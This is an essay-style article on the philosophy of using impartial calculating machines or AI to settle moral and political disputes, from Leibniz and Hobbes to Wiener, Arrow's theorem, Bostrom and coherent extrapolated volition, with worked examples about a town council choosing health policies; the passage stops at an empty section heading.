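# Whether hopes that a rational machine will settle moral and political disputes displace human responsibility

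## The idea of a machine that settles disputes

The appeal to the machine is the proposal that an impartial calculating machine should settle moral or political disputes. The idea is far older than the electronic computer. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to end controversies by turning them into calculations. In the late 1940s, after engineers had built the first large electronic calculators, a French friar imagined a machine that would make up for the failings of politicians.

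People have objected to this idea since it was first proposed, and Plato arguably anticipated them. The most serious objection concerns responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome when the choice is theirs, they have duties concerning it, and others may praise or blame them for it. Accountability is a further arrangement in which a named person must explain a decision to others who can question it, reverse it or punish the person for it. Critics think that appealing to a machine leaves responsibility with the same people but removes their accountability, and that some people find this convenient.

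### Sums, judges and slates

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates talks with a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a servant who had killed someone, and the servant died while the father waited for advice on what to do with him. Socrates asks what sort of disagreement turns people into enemies. People can settle a disagreement about numbers by doing the arithmetic, one about size by measuring, and one about weight by weighing. He suggests that the disagreements that last, even among the gods, are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, and good and bad.

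Socrates later blurs this division between questions with a procedure and questions without one a little. He observes that people in a law court argue about who the wrongdoer is, what he did and when, but never that a wrongdoer should go unpunished. So part of a quarrel that seems to be about justice is about facts, or about whether a rule that both sides accept covers the case. A calculating machine might well help with those parts.

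Thomas Hobbes doubted that calculation alone could settle a dispute, even in arithmetic. Chapter 5 of Part I of *Leviathan* (1651) defines reason as "nothing but Reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names, which a machine might also do. Writers on politics add up agreements to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right and wrong in private conduct. But Hobbes says that even the most practised reckoners make mistakes, and that a sum is not correct just because many people have approved it. When two people disagree over an account, nature provides no "right Reason" to settle the matter, so they must agree to treat the reason of some arbitrator or judge as right and abide by the sentence. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes applies the same argument to debates of every kind.

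For Hobbes, a dispute ends because the parties consent to a judge, and the judge's skill at calculation is secondary. He harshly criticizes people who think themselves wiser than everyone else and demand that right reason decide. He says they want only their own reason to prevail, and compares them to a card player who, after trump has been turned, treats as trump whatever suit he holds most of. The comparison would also apply to someone who proposes letting a machine decide after working out what its verdict will be.

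The chapter contains another warning relevant to machines. A householder who adds up the totals of his bills, without checking how each was calculated or what he is paying for, might as well have taken the whole account on trust. Hobbes says that someone who takes conclusions from authors in the same way does not know anything and only believes. Accepting a judgement because of who or what gave it, without understanding its reasons, is called deference.

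Leibniz thought disputes could be settled without an arbitrator. Gray (2016), in *“Let us Calculate!” Leibniz, Llull, and the Computational Imagination*, lists Hobbes's equation of reasoning with computation and the work of Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan philosopher, among Leibniz's inspirations. Llull had tried to convert people to Christianity by argument, working through the combinations of eighteen basic principles such as goodness, greatness and eternity. Leibniz disliked the list of principles but kept the underlying thought that complex ideas are compounds of simple ones.

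Leibniz's plan had two parts. The *characteristica universalis* was to be a written language with a sign for each simple idea, an alphabet of human thought in which people could express any claim. The *calculus ratiocinator* was to be a set of rules for operating on those signs. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) describes the purpose of the calculus as letting people assess the truth of any sentence in the language by mechanical computation. A mistake in reasoning would then show up as a calculation error.

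Leibniz described the result more than once. In *The Art of Discovery*, which *Computability and analysis* (2012) dates to 1685, people in dispute can simply say "Let us calculate, without further ado, to see who is right." In a version that *We must know -- We shall know* (2020) gives in Bertrand Russell's translation, two philosophers have no more need to dispute than two accountants, and sit down with pencils and slates, with a friend as witness if they like. Leibniz explains in *The True Method* that the loser would accept the answer because anyone could check the calculation, either by repeating it or by a test like casting out nines, which checks a sum by comparing remainders after division by nine. This is in effect a reply to Hobbes, since neither party has to trust a judge if each can check every step.

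In his appeals to patrons, as Gray shows, Leibniz promised nearly everything, including answers to hard theological, moral and legal questions. Elsewhere he was more careful. In *The True Method* he wrote that the method would extract everything possible from the information given, and he says that he always adds a qualification of this sort. In a letter of 1714, two years before his death, he still hoped to reduce "all truths of reason" to a kind of calculus, but he set errors of fact aside. People would therefore have to supply the facts for the calculation. In a moral dispute they would also have to supply definitions of words like "just" and "harm", and people who disagree about justice are likely to disagree about those definitions before the calculation begins.

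Leibniz never completed the language. Jonathan Swift mocked the whole approach in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where a professor's pupils turn iron handles on a frame of words so that anyone can write books on politics and law without genius or study. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no machine can decide, for every formula of the predicate calculus (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is valid. Their result rules out Leibniz's dream in its most ambitious form. In lectures published as *Logic Lectures* (2017), Kurt Gödel told students at Notre Dame that a machine with a crank could, given enough turns, write down every valid formula of this calculus. But someone waiting on an invalid formula would turn the crank forever without learning that it was invalid. The difficulty that Socrates raised is separate, and would remain even if a machine could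 decide validity.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) points out that almost no computers worthy of the name existed anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France.

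Dubarle reasoned from machines that existed or that engineers could clearly build. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would be some moments later, which showed that a machine could forecast human behaviour within limits. A chess-playing machine seemed feasible, which showed that a machine could pick a favourable move. He asked why a machine could not also collect data on production and markets, take account of average human psychology, and work out how a situation would most probably develop, and why a state apparatus could not then cover the whole system of political decisions. Such a machine would have to work with probabilities, because human affairs do not allow the exactness of ordinary calculation, but Dubarle thought this complicated the task without ruling it out. Drawing on John von Neumann's mathematical theory of games, he compared government to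 a game with many players and incomplete rules, and argued that the machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of it. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need to use any violence from outside the game.

Dubarle's motive is clearer in the original French than in Wiener's later English version. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to technocracy, reprints the original in full. In the French, the machine makes up for the obvious inadequacy of the "têtes" (heads) and of the customary apparatus of politics. In Wiener's translation, the inadequacy is that of "the brain" in dealing with that apparatus. Dubarle was complaining about politicians and their institutions, and the English turns this into a remark about human mental capacity.

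Dubarle did not recommend such a machine. He wrote of the dream, "For good or for ill, who knows", and ended his article with a warning. Predictions about people are unstable, because the rules of the human game change during play and players react to each result. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions would make the game stable enough for a machine. Either the mass of players must be ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, perhaps with some deliberate means of paralysing their awareness, or everyone must have the goodwill to hand decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. The second condition is uncomfortably close to Hobbes's arbitrator, and Dubarle said that Hobbes's Leviathan was a pleasant joke next to the political one now in prospect. He feared a world state in which the statistical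 happiness of the masses would require deliberate injustice.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954, quoted the article at length and called it very penetrating. In the revised text, however, he feared that a person or a group would use such machines, helpless in themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control of humanity by itself, because he thought it far too crude. That judgement belongs to its time, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. Political leaders, he added, might even gain such control without machines, by using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. Wiener thought this had already happened. Both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory to military and political strategy,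 and he described the result as a sort of governing machine, made up of a mechanistic technique and a machine-like group of men who used it to form policy.

Wiener based his argument about responsibility on a distinction between "know-how", the skill to achieve a purpose, and "know-what", the ability to decide what the purpose should be. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but little know-what, and so would accept machine-made decisions for their skill without asking much about the principles behind them. In W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a talisman for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener thought a decision machine that cannot learn would be just as literal. He compared a machine that learns to the genie a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Thousand and One Nights*, because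 its decisions need not be ones its owners would have made or could accept. He warned that anyone who hands responsibility to either kind of machine without understanding this casts it to the winds, "to find it coming back seated on the whirlwind."

Wiener warned against letting a machine decide our conduct unless we have first examined the laws of its action and know that it will act on principles acceptable to us. This exception is large, and defenders of delegation can use it to support their case.

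Wiener applied the same charge to organisations that use people as cogs and levers. He counted bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as machines, even though their parts are human, and thought that people who entrust their decisions to them run the same risk. Triclot describes a literal link between office and computer in France, where the computing pioneer Louis Couffignal modelled the logical design of his calculator on a room of clerks dividing up the work. The project failed and ended in 1952. If Wiener is right about bureaus, a critic of the appeal to the machine cannot simply contrast the machine with existing human institutions, because some of them already let people avoid responsibility.

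### Adviser, arbiter, ruler

These writers had very different machines in mind, and it helps to separate three roles. An adviser makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the person who asked, like the artificial moral advisers that some philosophers propose. An arbiter decides a dispute that the parties bring to it, as when an online marketplace's software rules on a disputed refund. A ruler makes policy on its own authority. The nearest present case, at least in title, is the AI system that Albania's government named as a minister in 2025.

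Hobbes's judge is an arbiter, though a human one. Leibniz's slates fit none of the roles well, because the disputants do the reckoning themselves and can see every step. Dubarle's machine is harder to place than its name suggests. It might only advise the state, but if the state always follows the advice and everyone else must cooperate or face ruin, the machine in effect rules the citizens. The roles can also blur in more ordinary settings, because an adviser whose recommendations nobody ever refuses is in practice an arbiter, even if its contract describes it as an adviser.

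### The critics' argument

The case against the appeal to the machine has four premises.

1. Moral and political disputes turn partly on values, and partly on who may decide.
2. A machine's verdict on such a dispute therefore rests on someone's choice of aim, data and rule.
3. Those who hand the dispute over stay responsible for the outcome, but others can no longer make them answer for it.
4. This is part of the attraction.

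Critics conclude that appealing to a machine to settle disputes displaces responsibility, because people treat their own decisions as the machine's and so neither feel responsible for them nor have to answer for them.

Suppose a town council cannot agree which of two clinics to close and asks a program to choose. The councillors disagree about how to weigh a long journey for a few patients against a short delay for many, and some of them think the patients should vote on it. This second disagreement is about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. A program could be excellent at predicting travel times without having the right to close a clinic.

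The case for premise 2 is that somebody has to tell the program whether to minimise deaths, costs or the longest journey, which records to use, and how to weigh one thing against another. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, made a similar point in *Le Monde* in 1980, in an essay that Pièces et main d’œuvre also reprint. He wrote that people always conceive and ask the questions that a computer answers, and that governing machines make their owners more effective but no wiser. Premise 2 depends heavily on premise 1. If there were a correct way to weigh journeys against delays, and the program had found it, the aim would no longer be merely someone's preference, and the only remaining objection would be about errors and bad data.

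Premise 3 combines a moral claim with a claim about institutions. The moral claim, which is Wiener's point about the whirlwind, is that the councillors are still responsible for the closure because they voted to consult the program and act on its answer. The institutional claim is that nobody can hold them to account. When patients protest, the councillors can point to the program, which no one can vote out. But a law could require one named councillor to defend the result in public and give that councillor the power to reverse it, and then the institutional claim would be false in that town. It is also much harder to deflect blame onto an adviser than onto an arbiter, since a person who takes advice has visibly made a decision.

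The fourth premise concerns motive. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener describes a desire to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors whose policies one may not question, or on a device that one cannot fully understand but that has a "presumed objectivity". His examples include castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first and firing squads issued with some blank cartridges. He admits that the motive is hard to establish in any concrete case, but he is sure that it plays a considerable role. The critics' argument does not depend on this premise. If the councillors had no wish to avoid responsibility when they turned to the program, the first three premises would still hold, and the complaint would be that they had unintentionally made themselves unaccountable.

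Another criticism is that the hope for such a machine is technocratic. Technocracy is rule by those with technical knowledge, on the ground that political problems have correct technical solutions. Many people who want a machine to decide have lost faith in experts and politicians, but critics reply that they are repeating the experts' own reasoning, with the expert's judgment now built into the machine. The charge goes back to the first French debate. Triclot calls Dubarle's governing machine a technocrat's dream. In September 1950 Albert Béguin, the editor of the review *Esprit*, drew on Dubarle's article to attack a "race" of technocrats who claimed to lead societies by no law except measurable efficiency and statistics. Dubarle, writing in the same issue, played the matter down, saying that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was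 time to think about it.

Defenders of delegation answer that human judges and officials are themselves often biased, inconsistent and unaccountable, so a rule that anyone can inspect and test may treat people more fairly than one person's discretion. They add that people who delegate are still exercising their responsibility if they choose the machine's aim openly, check its results and keep the power to overrule it.

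## Whether a moral or political dispute has an answer that can be calculated

Much of the critics' case rests on their first premise, that moral and political disputes are partly about values and partly about who may decide. Calculation can help with such disputes more than critics usually admit, and how much it helps depends on what the parties disagree about.

### Facts, weights and the right to decide

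People who disagree over a policy may disagree about the facts, such as how many patients it will help. Even if they agree on the facts, they may weigh values differently, with one caring more about total health and another about the people who are worst off. They may also disagree about who has the right to decide. A single argument often contains all three disagreements, and people do not always know which one they are having.

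Calculation helps most with the factual parts of a dispute. In an essay on whether humanity will come to agree about the good, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill give the example of two people who take opposite sides on euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalising it. They add that some moral disagreement comes from reasoning mistakes that people would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. Advanced AI seems well suited to finding both kinds of error, though nobody knows how much disagreement would remain.

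Calculation can work out what follows from the weights given to different outcomes, but those weights must first be supplied. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes an armed robot that sees one person about to shoot another and has a split second to act. Better prediction would help the robot, since the gunman may be a police officer and his target a danger to others. But a utilitarian calculation also needs "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes", and people engage in moral inquiry precisely because they lack these. On this view, the limit is epistemic, and a faster computer would not remove it.

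Some engineers hope to obtain the input from data, by training a machine on people's choices or on the conduct of a moral expert. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, replies that this raises the moral question again in another form, because someone must decide who the expert is, whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. People's choices may also be mistaken, and a record of what they value does not establish what they ought to value.

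Calculation helps least when the dispute is over who has the right to decide. A program can count votes, check who is eligible and show how a different electoral rule would have changed the result. But it cannot make the decision legitimate, because the losers will accept the count only if they already accept the electoral rule.

These three kinds of disagreement are sometimes hard to separate. Anyone who measures health has to decide how a year of life in pain compares with a year without pain, so a figure that looks like a fact may already contain a weight.

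### Two policies and one missing number

Suppose a town council must choose between two health policies. Policy A yields 100 units of health in total, of which 20 go to the worst-off. Policy B yields only 80 units, but 50 of them go to the worst-off. The councillors accept these figures and agree to score each policy as follows:

score = total + k × (gain to the worst-off)

Gains to the worst-off already count once in the total, so k is the extra weight given to those gains. If k is 0, a unit of health counts the same whoever gets it. If k is 1, a unit counts double when it goes to the worst-off.

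Policy A scores 100 + 20k and policy B scores 80 + 50k. The scores are equal when 20 = 30k, or k = 2/3. Policy A scores higher below that value, and policy B scores higher above it.

| k | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | A |
| 1/2 | 110 | 105 | A |
| 2/3 | 113.3 | 113.3 | Tie |
| 1 | 120 | 130 | B |
| 2 | 140 | 180 | B |

Suppose a better study revises the figures for policy A to 104 units in total and 23 for the worst-off. The value of k at which the policies tie rises from 2/3 to 24/27, or about 0.89. A councillor whose k is 0.8 preferred B before the study and prefers A after it, although her values have not changed. The study gives neither her nor anyone else a reason to hold one value of k instead of another.

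This example partly supports defenders of the machine. If the data had shown that A was better both in total and for the worst-off, A would win for any k that is not negative, which would settle the dispute. The councillors also do not need to agree on an exact k. If their values range from 0.1 to 0.5, all of them should choose A on the original figures. Their disagreement over k affects the choice only when some of their values fall above the tie and others below it, though arguably most lasting disputes are of that kind.

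A program could also catch a councillor contradicting herself. Suppose last year she voted to give up 10 units of total health so that the worst-off would gain 10 more. That vote implies a k of at least 1, but voting for A now would imply a k of at most 2/3. She would have to change one of her judgements or explain how the cases differ, but the inconsistency alone would not show which judgement is wrong.

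People can also dispute the formula. Someone who thinks that only the position of the worst-off matters will choose B however large the total under A. Gabriel describes moral theories in which all that matters is whether people have enough, and others in which rights limit what anyone may do for the general good. A councillor who thinks that A violates a patient's rights may reject it at every value of k.

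### Asking people for the number

If nobody can calculate k from the facts, the council might ask people for it. Suppose three voters give 0.1, 0.5 and 3. The middle value is 0.5, which selects policy A. The average is 1.2, which selects policy B. The poll does not settle which to use, so the council has to choose. Using the average also gives a voter who wants B a reason to report 30 instead of 3.

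The middle value of k has an advantage. If everyone accepts the formula and differs only over k, the policy that the middle voter prefers will beat every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote, leaving ties aside. This may not hold when voters care about more than one thing that the formula could weigh.

Suppose the council adds policy C, a cash grant that patients can spend on whatever care they like. It yields 60 units of health, 30 of them to the worst-off. Ann cares only about total health. Bashir uses the formula with k = 5. Chloe counts total health but adds 50 points to C for the freedom it allows patients.

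| Policy | Ann's score | Bashir's score | Chloe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 330 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 210 | 110 |

Ann ranks the policies A, B, C. Bashir ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, Ann and Chloe prefer A to B, Ann and Bashir prefer B to C, and Bashir and Chloe prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described the problem. The order of voting decides the result. If the council votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

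Adding up the scores produces a winner instead of a cycle. B gets 490 points, against 400 for A and 380 for C, but largely because Bashir uses bigger numbers. If he divides all his scores by ten, his ranking stays the same, but A wins with 220 points against 193 for B and 191 for C. Adding the scores makes sense only if one of Ann's points is worth as much as one of Bashir's, and deciding that it is requires another judgement about weights.

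The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take every voter's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking. The collective ranking must be complete and free of cycles. With at least two voters (but not infinitely many) and at least three options, no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

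- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

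A computer program that combines rankings is a rule of this kind, so the theorem applies to it as much as to a committee. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Systems that give points for each place in a voter's ranking avoid cycles but violate the third condition. The program's designer therefore has to choose which condition to give up, which supports the critics' second premise, that a machine's verdict rests on someone's choice of rule.

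People sometimes conclude too much from Arrow's theorem. It does not cover rules that use comparable strengths of preference, although those rules require comparing Ann's points with Bashir's. It is also not an obstacle when voters differ only over a single k, because the combinations of rankings that cause the problem do not arise. Most importantly, it is about combining preferences and has no bearing on whether one of the voters is right.

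### Whether a better reasoner could find it

The strongest reply to the critics starts from that last point. If a council polled its members on the height of a mountain, their answers would differ and the average might be absurd, but the mountain would still have a height. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a correct formula and a correct k, or at least a narrow correct range, and the voters may disagree only because the question is hard.

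The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human thinking. He argues that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should adopt its opinions, including those about morality, wherever that is feasible. One proposal he considers is to give the machine the goal of doing what is morally right and let it find out what that is. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom suggests that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

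This argument is valid, but it assumes that a machine that reasons better in general will also reason better about k. People can test that assumption on factual questions, such as by comparing a machine's forecasts of travel times with the journeys the council later measures. But no later event would show that k was 0.9. A machine's success in mathematics and physics would be some evidence that it also reasons well about value, but only to the extent that finding the right weight is the same sort of task.

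In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), R. J. Snell argues against the hope for a neutral reasoner. He is responding to a technology entrepreneur who wanted reason to act as an umpire between competing views of AI. Snell objects that calculating reason can find the means to a goal but cannot settle which goals are worth having. He argues that an umpire who understood only the physics of a moving ball would be useless because he would not know the point of the game. In Snell's view, judging goals requires a substantial account of the human good, which people get from a tradition, and he recommends Aristotle's.

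Snell thinks the Aristotelian account is true, so his argument threatens moral realism less than it may appear to. He denies only that anyone can reach that account from a position neutral between traditions, and he admits that many people will find it false or outdated. On his view, a machine could therefore be right about the human good and still seem partisan to everyone who started from a different tradition.

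The earlier New Atlantis essay argued that anyone who wanted to guarantee that robots acted ethically would first have to solve all of ethics. That may be true of a guarantee, but it is too strong as a general claim. The council only needs to know whether k is above or below 2/3 to choose between A and B. A better reasoner might show which it is while leaving most of moral philosophy unsolved.

### Extrapolated volition

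The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to reach an answer without requiring moral realism. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

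The proposal extends this idea to all of humanity. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. Moral philosophers have long imagined an ideal observer who judges with full information and no bias, but Yudkowsky's version starts from the minds of actual people.

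He describes three things that can go wrong when a machine extrapolates someone's wishes:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might want either of two things depending on chance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he did not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

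Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, and it should be easier to block an action than to bring one about. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about the details, and he says in the same paper that he might drop the whole idea the following year.

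Suppose a machine extrapolated the three voters' wishes by working out how each would choose between A and B after learning more and reflecting. Ann might give the worst-off no extra weight only because she has never thought about how they live, and Bashir might give them so much because he wrongly believes that nobody else helps them. If all three would end up with a k above 2/3, they would all choose B. But if their values ended at 0.3, 0.8 and 4, their wishes would still conflict. Extrapolation can therefore uncover an agreement that people would have reached themselves with enough knowledge and time. Where they would never have agreed, the machine has to leave the question open or apply a further rule for weighing their wishes.

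Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality is waiting to be found, and concludes that people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He also acknowledges that programmers must choose the starting definition of volition, and that different starting definitions may lead to different final ones. Although he designed the proposal to keep programmers from imposing their own morality, the verdict would still depend on someone's choice, as the critics' second premise claims.

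### Whether reflection converges

Extrapolation could settle many disputes only if reflection brings people closer to agreement. There are some grounds for hope that it does. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and over the last few centuries much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy.

Forethought thinks both observations are weak evidence. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate values can all want it, but they may want different things once technology lets them pursue those values precisely. A life designed for the most pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after strong pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation and the church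 gave up polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whichever way they go, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles.

The record of moral progress has its own problems as evidence. Modern people judge history by values that history gave them, so they naturally find the trend encouraging. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens cannot do this, so if they feel pain and fear, their treatment will not be corrected in the same way.

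The essay then argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people might come to share the correct beliefs, but most of them would probably find the correct view strange or even alien. They might accept it and fail to act on it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If moral realism is false and what is right depends on a person's own attitudes after reflection, people are more likely to care about the result, but there is little reason to expect people who start with different attitudes to reach the same conclusions.

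The second half of this argument relies on what Forethought calls "free parameters"; k is a simple example. Suppose two people reflect for a very long time and both become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. Correct facts and consistent reasoning don't settle these questions, just as better data didn't settle the value of k.

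The procedure of reflection also has free parameters. Someone has to decide how to weigh intuition against simplicity, how to resolve contradictions, and how far a person may move from her present views. Letting people's reflective selves choose the procedure does not help, because the procedure determines who those selves are. If a procedure turned Ann into a fanatic about the worst-off, she would probably approve of it afterwards, so her approval would prove very little. Forethought points out that claiming one procedure is objectively correct is hard to reconcile with the doubts about objective correctness that lead people to ground morality in their own attitudes.

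These are good reasons to doubt that reflection would produce complete agreement, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could settle an ordinary policy dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree on something close to the best possible future, which they think is a very narrow target. The council's target is much easier to reach. Three voters whose reflection ended with values of 1.1, 2 and 6 would disagree considerably about justice but would all choose B over A.

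People who never come to agree can also bargain. In another of the essay's examples, Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Councillors could do the same across several decisions, each giving way on the ones she cares less about. A program could search thousands of combinations for such a bargain without determining whose values were right. The bargain would end the quarrel without answering the moral question, and its terms would depend partly on how much power each side had at the start.

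### If citizens cannot recognise the answer

Suppose, finally, that moral realism is true, the correct k is 0.9, and a machine has found it. On the original figures, B is the right policy. But a mistaken machine could give the councillors the same value with the same confidence, and unlike the disputants Leibniz imagined, the losing side may be unable to check the reasoning.

Much depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance. If the machine can explain its reasons and Ann comes to see that they are good, the dispute ends by persuasion, with the machine as an adviser. But the explanation may well be too long or too strange to persuade her. Forethought observes that an argument that would convince people after millions of years of reflection may not convince them with the time and minds they have. Its example is explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If no explanation succeeds,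 the councillors can follow the machine only by deferring to it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would dismiss the idea of reflecting on the good, assume that reflection would not change their views, or see their idealised self as an unwelcome alien. For the last reaction, they cite an essay by Joe Carlsmith. In their example, someone buying his partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify favouring his partner over a stranger, but he might well buy the present anyway.

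Yudkowsky shares some of this reluctance. Among humans, he writes, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, but he would be cautious there too. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. It would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. On this approach, a verdict nobody understands could justify delaying or preventing something, but it would need much stronger support to justify a positive command.

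Gabriel argues more generally that the central task for AI is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. A realist can object that people have sincerely endorsed terrible principles before. In the council's case, rejecting a correct verdict in favour of B would deprive the worst-off of 30 units of health, even if the procedure were fair.

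That is a reason to take a better reasoner seriously, but the councillors would still have to judge whether to trust this machine as one, and they could not settle that by asking it. A councillor who votes for B on the machine's authority could tell a patient where the weight of 0.9 came from, but not why it is right.

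## What impartiality means and whether a machine can have it

People who would follow a machine whose reasoning they cannot check often say they would do so because it is impartial. But "impartial" has at least three senses, and a machine can be impartial in one without being impartial in the others. A program has nothing to win, whereas a minister wants to be re-elected and a judge may share the religion or social class of one of the parties. If that made the program's verdicts impartial in every sense, it would hardly matter who had chosen its aim, data and rule, and the critics' second premise would be much weaker.

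### Disinterest, equal weight and neutrality

Disinterest means that the judge neither gains nor loses from the outcome. Equal weight means counting everyone's interests the same, whether they are friends or strangers. Neutrality means not taking sides between the parties' values.

Someone can be disinterested in a dispute and still be unable to settle it neutrally. Suppose a deadlocked parliament asks a retired foreign judge whether abortion should be legal in the first months of pregnancy. She is past having children, belongs to no church and will never live under the law, so she has almost no personal stake in the answer. She still has to decide whether the fetus has a right to life and, if it does, whether the woman's right to control her own body outweighs it. Any answer that settles the case will favour one side's values. This includes letting each woman decide for herself, which someone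 who believes that abortion kills a person will regard as a defeat rather than a neutral compromise.

Giving equal weight to all interests does not help her much either, because she first has to know whose interests count. The council choosing between health policies agreed on who the patients were, but the parties to the abortion dispute disagree about whether the fetus's interests count.

A machine in the judge's place would have no body, property or career, so it might be even more disinterested than she is. Its maker may have a stake, though, as when someone asks the chatbot Grok, made by one of Elon Musk's companies, to settle an argument about those companies. Even a disinterested machine would face the same question about the fetus, which it could not answer merely by having no stake. The judge or the machine could stay neutral by setting out both cases fairly without choosing between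 them, but the parliament would still be deadlocked.

### The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

Philosophers imagined impartial judges of conduct long before anyone could build a machine that might serve as one. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that people judge their own conduct better when they imagine how an impartial spectator would see it. The spectator corrects for their ignorance and self-interest. He judges by feeling as well as reason, since the test is whether an informed onlooker could sympathise with what the person did.

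Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, sets out three standard criticisms of Smith's account. First, people build the spectator from the attitudes of their own society, so it is likely to share that society's biases. Second, Smith gives no clear procedure for consulting the spectator. Third, nobody can tell in advance whether the spectator's recommendations are justified.

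Tomczak thinks a machine might help with the first two problems. It could learn from a much wider range of circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime, and people know how to ask it questions. But a machine that has learned only from our society may amplify the faults in our judgement. The third problem also remains, because if the machine's answer differs from that of a person's own inner spectator, she has no independent way to tell which is right. Tomczak holds that the person remains responsible for the judgement.

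Roderick Firth turned a similar figure into a theory of what moral statements mean. On his 1952 account, calling an act right means roughly that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six traits:

- It knows every non-ethical fact.
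- It can imagine and use all those facts at once.
- It is disinterested.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- It is otherwise a normal person.

The observer has to know all the facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant would already assume an answer to the moral question.

Such an observer would settle the abortion dispute if every ideal observer reacted to the law the same way, but the six traits do not obviously guarantee this. Normal people differ in temperament, so two observers might know everything about pregnancy, imagine it vividly from every side, and still react differently. If they did all approve of the same law, they would be taking a side. Firth's theory would make that side correct, but the people who lost would not see the verdict as neutral.

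### An adviser tuned to its user

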